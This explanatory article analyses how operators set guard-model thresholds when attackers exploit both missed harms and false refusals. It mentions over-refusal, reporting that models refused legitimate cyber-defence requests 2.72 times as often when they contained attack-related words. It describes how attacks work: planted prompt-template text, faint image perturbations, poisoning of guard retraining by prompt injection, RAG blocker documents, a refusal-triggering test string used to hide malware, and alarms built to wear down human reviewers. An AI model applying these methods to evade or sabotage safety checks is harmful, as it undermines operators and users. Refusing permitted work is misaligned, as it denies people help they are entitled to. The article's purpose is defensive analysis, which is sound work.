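# Setting guard-model thresholds when attackers can exploit both missed harms and false refusals

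## What does a guard's threshold decide, and who gains from each kind of error?

Most login systems stop accepting passwords for an account after a certain number of wrong ones. This limit keeps an attacker from running through millions of guesses by machine, but it also lets anyone who knows the account's name lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which sets the current rules of the US standards institute NIST, allows at most 100 failures in a row. That limit balances the chance of a lucky guess (1 in 10,000 for a hundred tries at a six-digit code) against the trouble of restoring a locked account.

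*Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014) recounts how Microsoft changed its recommended limit for Windows from 50 wrong passwords to 5 and then to 10. The limit of 50 allowed an attacker up to 200 guesses an hour. The limit of 5 locked out too many legitimate users, often because a phone or an app kept retrying an old password. None of these limits protected against attackers who lock users out on purpose, since a script can enter 50 wrong passwords about as easily as 5.

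Many operators of AI systems run a *guard model* alongside the main one, a classifier that determines whether to block a request or a reply. Some guards are separate models, and others use the main model's internal states. The guard scores each request and blocks those that score above a *threshold* set by the operator, so a lower threshold is stricter. A high threshold helps jailbreakers, who disguise harmful requests so that the system will answer them, while a low one helps attackers who want other people's ordinary requests refused. If the operator changes only the threshold, any change that hinders one kind of attacker helps the other.

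### From a request to a score

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts guards by whether they act on the request before it reaches the main model, inside the main model's computation, or on the reply. Blocking the request before it reaches the main model saves computing because the main model never runs. AI agents also use software tools, so there are more places to check. *May 2026* (UiPath, 2026), release notes from an automation company, lists a harmful-content guard that can run before and after an agent's calls to its language model or its tools.

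A guard can also check a reply while the model is generating it. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one that rereads the answer after every sentence and stops it as soon as the probability of harm reaches the threshold. This cuts off a harmful answer partway, but a harmless answer of twenty sentences has to stay under the threshold twenty times to finish.

Many guards are themselves language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", and their score comes from the step just before the answer. At that step the model assigns every candidate word a number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word likelier. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turn the two relevant logits, $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$, into a probability of harm:

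$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Equal logits give a score of 0.5, and an "unsafe" logit 2 higher than the "safe" one gives 0.88. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the guard for a grade from 0 to 9. It averages all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, rather than using the single digit the model would print, so a request can score 6.3 as well as 6. A second prompt asks how harmless the request is, and the final score averages the first grade with 9 minus the second. Fine gradations matter to the operator because if a guard returned only 0.01 or 0.99, every threshold between those two numbers would give the same verdicts.

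Guard scores can also measure different things. Ding and colleagues trained a guard, FlexGuard, to score the severity of harm from 0 to 100, and they suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. Severity differs from the probability of harm, since a guard may be nearly certain that a message contains a mild insult. This difference is probably one reason older guards adapt badly to a change of policy. Even when Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each level of strictness, one guard, Qwen3Guard, lost 19.2 percent of its F1 (an accuracy measure that falls with both kinds of error) between strict and loose enforcement. An operator can tolerate more or less suspicion by moving the threshold, but that doesn't change what the guard was trained to treat as suspicious.

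The large cloud companies sell guards and let customers choose how strict they are. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes three settings, which differ in how confident the service must be before it flags something. "High" flags only near-certain violations. "Low and above" flags anything with a slight indication of one, and Google warns that it blocks a lot of harmless material. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is instead the strictest setting, and it blocks whatever the classifier rates as harmful with even low confidence. An operator who switched from one service to the other and kept everything on "High" would go from one extreme of strictness to the other. Microsoft bases its threshold on severity, and by default blocks prompts and replies of medium severity or worse. Customers can change the level for each category of risk, or have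 the guard annotate a request without blocking it.

### Two errors and one curve

A *false positive* is a harmless request that the guard blocks, and a *false negative* is a harmful request that it lets through. Some operators deliberately accept a great many false positives. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the guards against cyberattacks to block requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, with this "safety margin", a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, which would have done little harm anyway.

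How much of each error a guard makes varies widely. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, compared four guards on the same items:

| Guard | Harmless items blocked | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

One pair of error rates is not enough to tell whether a guard is good or merely strict. ShieldGemma raises few false alarms but misses half of the harmful items. Judging from this table alone, a lower threshold might give it error rates much like WildGuard's. Aegis makes more errors of both kinds than WildGuard at these settings, so WildGuard is preferable here regardless of which error is considered worse.

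The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of harmful requests that the guard catches against the share of harmless ones that it blocks, at every threshold. When the threshold is above every score, the guard blocks nothing, and the curve is at the bottom left corner of the plot. As the threshold falls, the guard catches more harmful requests and wrongly blocks more harmless ones, until it blocks everything at the top right. A guard that scored requests at random would trace the diagonal between those corners, and a good guard's curve lies far above it. Choosing a threshold fixes one *operating point* on the curve.

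*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports two operating points for Claude Sonnet 4 as a phishing detector. Recalibrating it to reduce false positives lowered the share of legitimate emails it flagged from 4.0 to 0.8 percent, but also lowered the share of phishing emails it caught from 93.8 to 87.5 percent.

Retraining a guard can change the curve itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company retrained Fable 5's biology guard on a more detailed account of what to allow. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company checked that the new guard still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no miss rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from a better curve and how much from a more lenient threshold.

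### The cheapest threshold when nobody is gaming it

Suppose for now that nobody adapts to the guard and that the operator wants to minimize the total cost of errors. Consider the requests with a given score $s$. Let $f_1(s)$ be how common that score is among harmful requests and $f_0(s)$ how common it is among harmless ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of all requests that are harmful, and let $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ be the costs of one false positive and one false negative.

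If the guard blocks these requests, the operator pays for the harmless ones among them, an amount proportional to $(1-\pi) f_0(s)\, C_{FP}$. If the guard lets them through, the operator pays for the harmful ones, in proportion to $\pi f_1(s)\, C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\, C_{FP}}{\pi\, C_{FN}}$$

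The left side is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common this score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The right side is the same for every request, so if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the rule is equivalent to a single score threshold. The slope of the ROC curve at any operating point equals the likelihood ratio there, so expected loss is lowest where the slope equals the right side.

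Which threshold is better depends heavily on the share of traffic that is harmful. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 emails are phishing. The more lenient of the two thresholds in Bista and colleagues' phishing test avoids about 314 false alarms and lets about 13 more phishing emails through. It is the better choice only if a missed phishing email does less harm than about 25 false alarms. If half of the emails were phishing, it would be better only if a miss did less than about half as much harm as a false alarm.

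The same arithmetic applies to choosing between two guards. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports tests of three unnamed cloud platforms from early 2025, each at its strictest settings, on 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. One platform's input filter blocked 6 harmless prompts and 112 jailbreaks. Another's blocked 131 harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions, and 114 jailbreaks. The difference of two jailbreaks could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, and one request in a thousand is harmful, the second platform would be the better choice only if a missed jailbreak did at least about 7,700 times as much harm as a wrongly refused question. A ratio that high seems plausible when the possible harm is a biological weapon, which is the kind of harm Anthropic cited for launching Fable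 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

In an artificial example of the rule, harmless scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0, harmful scores follow one with mean 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The two weighted costs, $(1-\pi)\,C_{FP}$ and $\pi\, C_{FN}$, are equal. If one request in a hundred is harmful, this means the cost of a miss is 99 times the cost of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio at score $s$ is $e^{4s-8}$, which passes 1 at $s = 2$, halfway between the means.

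| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 16.0% |

If the weighted cost of false positives were ten times that of missed harms, the best threshold would rise only to about 2.58, where the guard blocks 0.5 percent of harmless requests and misses 7.7 percent of harmful ones. The best threshold is fairly insensitive to the cost ratio, so an operator can set it with only a rough idea of the costs. Zhang and colleagues say they aim to minimise the unweighted sum of the jailbreak success rate and the false positive rate, which amounts to assuming that the weighted costs are equal, whether or not they are for a given operator.

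The analysis so far treats the two score distributions as fixed. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the data in operation follow the same distribution as the data the designers collected. An intelligent opponent violates this assumption by changing requests in response to the guard, and the threshold chosen to minimise cost can then be a poor one.

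### Two attackers with different access

Researchers studying spam filters and intrusion detectors had already named both kinds of attack. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, follow a taxonomy by Marco Barreno and co-workers in which *integrity* attacks try to raise a detector's false negative rate and *availability* attacks try to raise its false positive rate. Biggio and colleagues define the same pair by who gets access. An integrity violation lets the attacker reach the service or resource that the classifier protects, while an availability violation denies it to legitimate users. The second definition is more useful here because it identifies who gains. Applied to guard models, it distinguishes an *evasion attacker*, who disguises harmful requests so that the guard passes them, from a *denial attacker*, who makes the guard block other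 people's harmless requests.

A denial attacker may only want to sabotage a rival's product, but denial can also be a step towards evasion. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send a detector large amounts of junk until the false alarms force its operator to turn it off.

In the normal-score example, with a threshold of 2, the evasion attacker has to lower a typical harmful request's score by 2 points, and the denial attacker has to raise a typical harmless request's score by 2. With a threshold of 1, the distances are 3 and 1. They add up to 4 at any threshold between the two means because the means are 4 points apart, and only a better guard can widen that gap.

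An evasion attacker writes their own request and sees whether it got through. Zhang and colleagues model an attacker who can refine a request over several rounds, using earlier replies. A denial attacker, however, has to get text into somebody else's request to make the guard misjudge it. This is harder than locking a stranger out of an account, which requires only the account's name.

Guards check more than what users type. Google's service scans PDFs and Word documents, and a guard on an agent's tools may check whatever those tools return. A stranger's text in a shared file or web page can therefore become part of what the guard scores for an honest user. Planting text in material that an AI system reads, in order to change what the system does, is called *prompt injection*. The usual target is the main model, but researchers have also measured attacks aimed at the guard.

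### Strategies and equilibria

Once attackers respond to the guard, the best threshold and the attackers' behavior depend on each other. In game theory, a *mixed strategy* means choosing at random with set probabilities. For example, a guard could pick a strict or a lenient threshold with equal probability for each request. Attackers may know the probabilities but not which threshold their next request will meet.

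A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. If a strict threshold drives evasion attackers away, their absence makes a lenient threshold better for the defender, and a lenient threshold brings them back, then no fixed pair of choices is stable. An equilibrium then requires both sides to randomise their choices, which is called playing a mixed strategy.

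A *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the outcome when the operator commits to a strategy first and attackers respond to it. The operator works out how each attacker would respond to every possible threshold, or mixture of thresholds, and picks the one that leads to the smallest loss. This order usually suits guard models better, because a deployed guard stays in place while attackers probe it. It also fits the cautious assumption, which Kloft and Laskov borrow from cryptography, that a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Commitment can change the operator's choice. In a month without attacks, a lenient threshold would produce a smaller loss, and an operator who assumed the attackers would stay away regardless would switch to it. An operator who has committed may keep the strict threshold because it is the reason they stayed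 away.

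## How can an attacker make a guard refuse honest users?

Many people reach a language model through client software that wraps their input in a prompt template, which is fixed text stored in a configuration file. An attacker who can edit that file can add text to every request the user sends. The guard scores the user's question together with the added text, so it can refuse even an ordinary question. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that about 30 characters of added text can make a guard block nearly everything a user asks.

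### Planted text in prompt templates

The study, which first appeared in 2024, considers four attackers. Two plant text in the victim's template. One of these has a copy of the safeguard's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other can only send requests and read the replies. The remaining two slip bad examples into the model's fine-tuning data. One wants the model to refuse everything, and the other wants it to refuse only requests that contain a chosen sentence.

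An attacker could reach a template by exploiting a security flaw in the client, or could publish an attractive one for people to download. Someone who can already write to a victim's files could do much more harm than causing refusals, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao argue that the victim is less likely to notice this attack than a client that shuts down.

They tested three generations of Llama Guard, the guard model that Meta publishes openly. They also tested Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are main models with their own safety training rather than separate guards. They measured success as the share of harmless test requests that the safeguard refused. The requests included short general questions, programming tasks, and mathematics and logic problems. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs of each experiment.

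With the weights of Llama Guard 3 and a vocabulary of plain English words, the attack blocked 97.4 percent of harmless requests, using 30 characters on average. The following results are for planted text with no limits on vocabulary:

| Safeguard | Weights known, text at the end | Weights known, random position | Weights unknown, text at the end | Weights unknown, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
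| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | not tested | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 15.5% | 12.0% |

A template puts the planted text in the same place every time, so the lower success rate in random positions offers a victim little protection. Longer requests were harder to block, presumably because the planted text made up a smaller share of the guard's input. Llama Guard became easier to attack with each generation. When the attacker knew the model's weights and the planted text was in random positions, the success rate was 53.5 percent on the first version, 79.6 percent on the second and 83.5 percent on the third.

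Zhang, Xiong and Mao credit GPT-4o's resistance to its reasoning ability, but this seems doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The comparison also mixes two kinds of safeguard. GPT-4o's figure measures how easily a main model refuses, so we may learn little from it about a guard that OpenAI or anyone else runs beside that model.

Planted text that worked on one safeguard often failed on another. Text tuned on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, to block 65.8 percent of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7 percent. Operators who deploy an openly published guard unchanged are therefore the most exposed, because an attacker can tune the text on an exact copy.

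Ten bad training examples also made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4 percent of harmless requests. With twenty examples built around a trigger sentence, it refused 77.8 percent of harmless requests containing that sentence. The trigger was an ordinary, polite instruction that would not look suspicious in a template. The same two methods made GPT-4o refuse 2.3 percent and 12.5 percent, respectively.

The researchers then tried two existing defences, both designed against jailbreaks. One randomly alters parts of the request before the safeguard reads it, and the other adds text tuned to counteract the attacker's text. Both reduced the attack's success, but they made the safeguards perform badly on ordinary traffic, catching less than 30 percent of harmful requests and blocking more than 10 percent of harmless ones. On an ROC plot, these results are not far above the diagonal, which represents random guessing.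 They rule out these two defences but leave open whether a better guard could resist both attackers.

All of these figures are based on verdicts at each safeguard's usual setting. They don't measure how far the planted text moved the underlying score, so an operator can't use them to estimate how much a higher threshold would have helped.

### Altered pictures and poisoned retraining

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and AI companies have since replaced them several times. The closest tests from 2026 used other attacks on newer guards, so it is unclear how well a current text guard would withstand a planted template.

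*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require a break-in. Shi and colleagues altered harmless photographs too faintly for people to notice. In their scenario, an attacker posts such pictures on social media or in image libraries, and when someone downloads one and uploads it to an editing service, the service blocks the request. The attacker can't know what that person will ask for, so they measured success on realistic requests that they had not used to prepare the pictures.

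An attack on four guards that read both images and text changed each pixel's colour values by at most 16 steps out of 255, and the guards blocked the altered pictures in 76 to 86 percent of tests. With at most 8 steps, they blocked them in 70 to 81 percent. Attackers could also choose which violation the guard reported. When they aimed for violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision gave that label to about 80 percent of the pictures. An operator who suspends accounts after repeated violations could therefore suspend people for posting harmless photographs.

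This attack also requires the guard's weights. Pictures prepared against one guard set off the others less than 4 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues, who ran the tests, suggest that a company sabotaging a rival would welcome this, since the pictures would not affect its own guard. Simple defences had little effect. In a test where 78 percent of altered pictures set off the guard, compressing them first reduced that to 71 percent, and the best of three filters reduced it to 61 percent.

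An attacker can also corrupt a guard without access to its weights if the operator keeps retraining it on new attacks. In Rapid Response, the operator collects jailbreaks that got past the guard, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the guard on the results. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) say in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic's safeguards use this approach, and they tested a research version of it with Llama Guard 4. The attacker submits working jailbreaks that contain a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variations. That model then writes harmless requests, which enter the training data labeled "unsafe".

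Eighteen such submissions were enough to poison up to 1 percent of the training data. When the attack targeted professional law, the retrained guard blocked 98 percent of harmless questions on that subject. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked 78 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent of questions on other subjects. Targeting the multiple-choice format worked even better, and the guard blocked every question in that format. Without the poisoning, it blocked almost none of these.

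Huang and colleagues point out that a guard with too many false positives may force its operator to raise the threshold and catch fewer harmful requests. If the false positives are confined to law questions, raising the threshold would be a poor fix because it would also loosen the guard on every other subject. An operator who watches only the overall false positive rate might not notice the problem.

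In the researchers' tests, the attack failed completely when a model trained to ignore planted instructions wrote the variations. The false positive rate on law questions fell from 98 percent to zero. But the researchers used fixed, handwritten injections, and they expect an attacker who adapted to this defence to do better.

### Refusals hidden in retrieved documents

Many AI systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches a collection for the documents closest to the user's question and gives them to the main model along with the question. If the collection includes web pages, reviews or customer feedback, anyone who can post there can add text to a stranger's request. In the experiments so far, the refusals triggered by such planted text came from the main model's safety training and caution. A separate guard that scored the assembled prompt would receive the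 same text.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied "blocker" documents, each of which stops the system from answering a single question. A restaurant owner might plant one to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, and someone with a criminal record might plant one to keep that record from coming up. Shafran and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the wording of the question, can add and edit one document, and can query the system freely, but doesn't know which models it uses.

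The researchers drew 100 questions from each of two standard collections, and counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the blocker was added but not afterwards. Blockers refined by trial and error jammed between 28 and 73 percent of questions, depending on the setup and on which of six open models gave the answer, even though the model usually read four clean documents alongside the blocker. Refining a blocker for one question took about 160 rounds of 32 attempts, or roughly 5,000 queries, so an operator who watches for repeated questions would have a good chance of noticing.

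A simpler blocker that only instructed the model to refuse needed no refining and jammed between 5 and 90 percent of questions, depending on the setup.

Only some of the blockers were designed to trigger a safety refusal. Others were designed to make the model say it lacked the information, which would not count as a false positive in a guard's statistics. Users have little reason to suspect sabotage in either case, since language models often decline to answer.

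Shafran and colleagues also found that the model with the best safety scores, Llama 2 7B, was the easiest to jam. A more cautious model would plausibly be easier to push into refusing, but the comparison with safety scores covers only three small models. Blockers prepared against the small models jammed at most 13 percent of questions on larger commercial models. Blockers prepared directly against GPT-4o jammed 10 percent.

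*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack designed to trigger a model's safety training. The attacker plants a text that is similar enough to the target question for the search to find it and also contains an obviously forbidden request. The model reacts to the forbidden request and refuses to answer the user's question. The attacker doesn't need to access or query the model, but does need to know what people will ask.

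Suo and colleagues tested eight models on three collections, leaving out questions that the systems couldn't answer anyway. Planting one text per question made the models refuse 65 to 97 percent of questions on HotpotQA, whose documents come from Wikipedia, and 25 to 69 percent on the other two collections. GPT-4 refused 79 percent of the HotpotQA questions and about 25 percent of those in the other collections. An attacker who also knows the search component can write one text that triggers refusals for several questions. On HotpotQA, 785 planted texts in a collection of 5.2 million made GPT-3.5 refuse 92 percent of 4,232 questions, or about five questions per text.

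The two teams tried several of the same defences, with conflicting results. When Shafran and colleagues had another model reword the user's question, jamming fell to between 2 and 16 percent. But rewording didn't hinder MutedRAG at all, probably because a forbidden request stays forbidden however the user phrases the question beside it. Retrieving more documents diluted the blockers. With one model, going from five documents to ten reduced jamming from 39 to 26 percent. MutedRAG, however, became more successful with more documents.

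Both teams had better results with filters for unnatural text. These measure *perplexity*, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability. The refined blockers averaged a perplexity of 291, against 16 for clean documents, and MutedRAG's texts also stood out. But attackers could write more natural text, and the plain order to refuse already reads normally. In a small test, Shafran and colleagues also tried two ways of training the main model to ignore instructions inside documents, SecAlign and StruQ. SecAlign held jamming to 20 percent or less, though they warn that a model trained this way may also ignore instructions it should follow. With StruQ, the refined blockers mostly did better than against an undefended model, and in one setup they jammed 80 percent of questions.

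The other texts in the collection may matter more than any of these defences. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested the blocker attacks on standard collections and then on enlarged ones with many more texts that gave the right answer. On one collection, the blocker that orders a refusal succeeded 85 percent of the time before the enlargement and 3 percent of the time after it. The search had mostly stopped retrieving the blocker because so many other texts were just as close to the question. Blockers are therefore probably most effective on obscure subjects, such as a single restaurant or a private person's past, where one individual is also likely to have a strong reason to plant them.

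### The test string that stopped Claude

For a time, anyone could make Anthropic's model Claude refuse by using a fixed string of characters from the company's documentation. Since Claude 4, classifiers have been able to stop a reply partway through. Anthropic published the string, which triggered such a refusal every time, so that developers could test whether their software handled it.

Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists documents, support tickets, the output of software tools and shared chats among the places where an attacker could put the string, so it didn't have to come from the user. One copy could make Claude refuse every later message in a conversation, because chat software usually sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. The refusals continued until the software deleted the message containing the string or started a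 new conversation.

Some people who used the string in early 2026 were protecting their own websites. The blogger Aphyr, who was receiving a lot of spam written by language models, added it to every page of a personal site. In Aphyr's tests, Claude seemed to ignore the string in ordinary text and react only where the page marked it as code. When someone asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. Readers discussed adding the string to their code repositories.

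Site owners have a reasonable claim to decide whether AI systems may read their pages, and Aphyr was open about what the string did. But the person who asked Claude about a page may have been honest too, and got a refusal with a misleading explanation. Claude could not distinguish a site owner's copy of the string from a saboteur's.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer works. While it worked, changing a guard's threshold would have made no difference, because a fixed rule triggered the refusal. Developers could protect themselves by deleting the string from any text before passing it to Claude. This barely affected honest users, because nobody needs to send the string in an ordinary request.

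Filtering out a trigger does much more harm when honest users also say it. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes robots that halt when their microphones pick up a short, false safety warning. A filter that removed such warnings would stop the attack, but the robot would also ignore people in danger.

### False alarms that help evasion

An attacker can also use a refusal to hide something harmful from inspection. Suppose a company has an AI agent examine submitted software, and the software contains text that makes the agent's model refuse. Olejnik explains in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that the model then stops before calling any of its checking tools, and that the record of the run can look like a normal completion. If the company's system treats a finished run without findings as a pass, the guard's false positive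 causes the inspection to miss the harmful software.

Olejnik recommends recording such a run as an incomplete assessment and repeating it with another method, such as a filter that doesn't use a language model. *From Shield to Target* (2026) demonstrates an attack that exhausts a guard's computation so that the guard returns no verdict, and the same precaution would help against it.

Malware authors appear to have tried this. Frichette notes that Claude's test string has turned up in real malware, but does not say whether it stopped anyone's analysis. This is weak evidence that the technique works, and the string itself is now useless.

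Other text might serve the same purpose, because language models already refuse a good deal of legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports on 2,390 requests from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a defender's request contained words associated with attacks. They also refused more often when defenders said they had permission. Malware is full of attack-related words even when its author hasn't planted any to trigger a refusal, so an analyst who relies on one AI system may already be close to a refusal.

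Attackers can also try to make the people who review a guard's alarms stop trusting it. Kloft and Laskov gave the example of an attacker who wears the operator down with a flood of junk. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) tested a subtler method, which produces alarms that look like mistakes. Rusert imagines a website with a classifier that looks for, say, hate speech and a separate detector that flags posts altered to fool the classifier. Human moderators review the flags. The attack adds words to a post that set off the detector while the classifier still gives the right answer. A moderator who opens the flagged post sees that it was classified correctly, and may take the next flag less seriously.

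Rusert ran the attack on three detectors and four collections of news items and film reviews. The detectors' accuracy fell by between 20 and 71 percentage points on average, depending on the detector and the collection. In a small study, three people judged 40 texts of each kind. They agreed with the detector on 41 percent of the RedHerring texts, 67 percent of texts doctored in the usual way and 87 percent of untouched ones.

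This shows that the alarms look wrong to people, even though they were technically correct because someone had doctored the text. The attack depends on reviewers ignoring real alarms after seeing many like these, but Rusert didn't test whether they do.

Rusert proposes overruling the detector whenever the classifier is confident, since attacks on the classifier tend to lower its confidence. For one detector on the news items, this raised accuracy on RedHerring texts from 35 to 83 percent and lowered it on real attacks from 97 to 89 percent. The operator has to set another threshold, for how confident the classifier must be to overrule the detector. A lower threshold prevents more false alarms but misses more real attacks.

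### What each attack requires

These attacks differ greatly in what they ask of the attacker:

| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Why the text escapes notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted template text | The victim's template | The guard's weights, or many test queries | The client adds it to each request |
| Altered pictures | Anywhere people find images | The guard's weights | The changes are too faint to see |
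| Poisoned retraining | Jailbreaks that the operator collects | How the operator retrains the guard | It is in the training data, never in the victim's request |
| Blocker document | One document in the collection | The question; test queries for the refined version | The system retrieves it out of the user's sight |
| MutedRAG | One or more documents in the collection | The likely questions | The system retrieves it out of the user's sight |
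| Claude's test string (until 2026) | A page, file or message that Claude would read | That the system ran on Claude | It sat inside a long page, file or log |
| RedHerring | The attacker's own posts | Scores from the classifier and the detector | Moderators see it, but it looks harmless |

Keeping a guard's weights private removes most of the danger from altered pictures and makes template attacks harder, but it doesn't protect against planted documents. Planted documents are probably the more realistic threat to most operators, because an attacker can post a review or a web page without breaking into anything or knowing how the guard works.

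How easily the victim can find the attacker's text also matters. Zhang, Xiong and Mao note that users can defeat the template attack by inspecting their configuration files, and advise anyone who gets many refusals to do so. That advice is little help to someone whose AI agent has just read forty web pages, any of which could contain the text that made it stop.

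## Why does a single fixed threshold invite evasion?

Suppose attackers try only to evade the guard, not to cause false refusals. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, the best threshold was 2, where the guard missed 2.3 percent of harmful requests. That figure holds only while attackers ignore the guard. An attacker who knows the threshold, or finds it by trial and error, can reword a request that scored 4 until it scores just under 2. Once every attacker does this, the guard misses all of their requests and still blocks 2.3 percent of harmless ones.

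The threshold still limits what attackers can get if disguising a request makes it less useful. Someone who wants detailed instructions may have to settle for a vaguer answer. Lowering the threshold then pushes attackers towards weaker attacks, but it also causes more false positives.

The smaller the penalty for disguising an attack, the further detection falls. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) models an attacker who alters messages before they reach a detector and incurs a penalty that grows with the alteration. If the penalty is very large, the attacker leaves the messages alone and the usual ROC curve applies. As the penalty approaches zero, so does the detection rate of a detector that doesn't account for tampering. A detector that does account for it performs better, but still worse than it would with no attacker. An ROC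 curve measured on last year's jailbreaks therefore probably overstates how well a guard model will detect next year's.

### Attackers who choose only whether to attack

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, made one of the first comparisons between setting a detector by decision theory and by game theory. They studied software that flags possible fraud, and had made the same comparison for intrusion detectors in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003). Their decision-theoretic version treats the fraud rate as fixed, just as the cost formula for guards treated the share of harmful requests. In the game-theoretic version, people decide whether to commit fraud after considering how likely the software is to catch them.

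Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that firms usually pay less if they set a detector using game theory rather than decision theory, which often makes it too strict or too lenient. The exception is when both sides choose at the same time and the two methods recommend similar settings, in which case decision theory costs the same or less. Game theory also needs estimates of what each user stands to gain or lose, which are harder to get than a fraud rate. Similarly, operators of guard models can estimate the share of harmful requests by having people read a sample, but they can hardly know what a successful jailbreak is worth to the person who wrote it.

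*Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) restates the fraud model and corrects part of its solution. A user gains $\mu$ from committing fraud and pays a penalty $\beta$ if the firm finds out. If the software detects a share $P_D$ of frauds and the firm investigates every alarm, fraud brings in $\mu - P_D\,\beta$ on average. The firm does best at the operating point where $P_D = \mu/\beta$, which makes this average gain zero. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, it needs to catch only a quarter of frauds. Catching more would add false alarms without deterring anyone, since nobody commits fraud in equilibrium.

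Van Binsbergen and Marx also argue that the contrast between the two theories is overdrawn. Decision analysis gives the same answer in a game like this one, where the firm moves first, if the analyst replaces the fixed fraud rate with a prediction of how users will respond. This seems right. An operator can still minimise the total expected loss from errors, as long as it doesn't treat the attackers' behaviour as constant.

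A single operating point is enough in the fraud model because the user has only two options and the software catches any fraud with the same probability. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2016) make a similar assumption in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, where one attacker might target several computers. The attacker chooses which machines to attack, and each machine's detector misses any attack with a set probability. At the defender's best settings, every machine belongs to at least one of the attacker's best sets of targets. If a machine belonged to none of them, the defender could make its detector slightly less sensitive and reduce false alarms without helping the attacker.

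Jailbreakers can choose how strong an attack to send. With a fixed threshold, the chance of detection jumps from zero to certainty at a single score, so an attacker who knows that score can stay below it with no risk of detection.

### A strict or a lax threshold

A small game shows what the operator can do about this. The operator chooses either a strict threshold, which loses them 3 points through false positives, or a lax one, which loses them 1. The attacker chooses a strong or a weak attack. A strong attack gains the attacker 10 points if it passes and loses them 2 if it is caught, and only the strict threshold catches it. A weak attack always passes and gains the attacker 4 points. When an attack passes, the operator loses as many points as the attacker gains. Each attacker gets one attempt.

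| | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lax threshold | Operator pays 11, attacker earns 10 | Operator pays 5, attacker earns 4 |
| Strict threshold | Operator pays 3, attacker loses 2 | Operator pays 7, attacker earns 4 |

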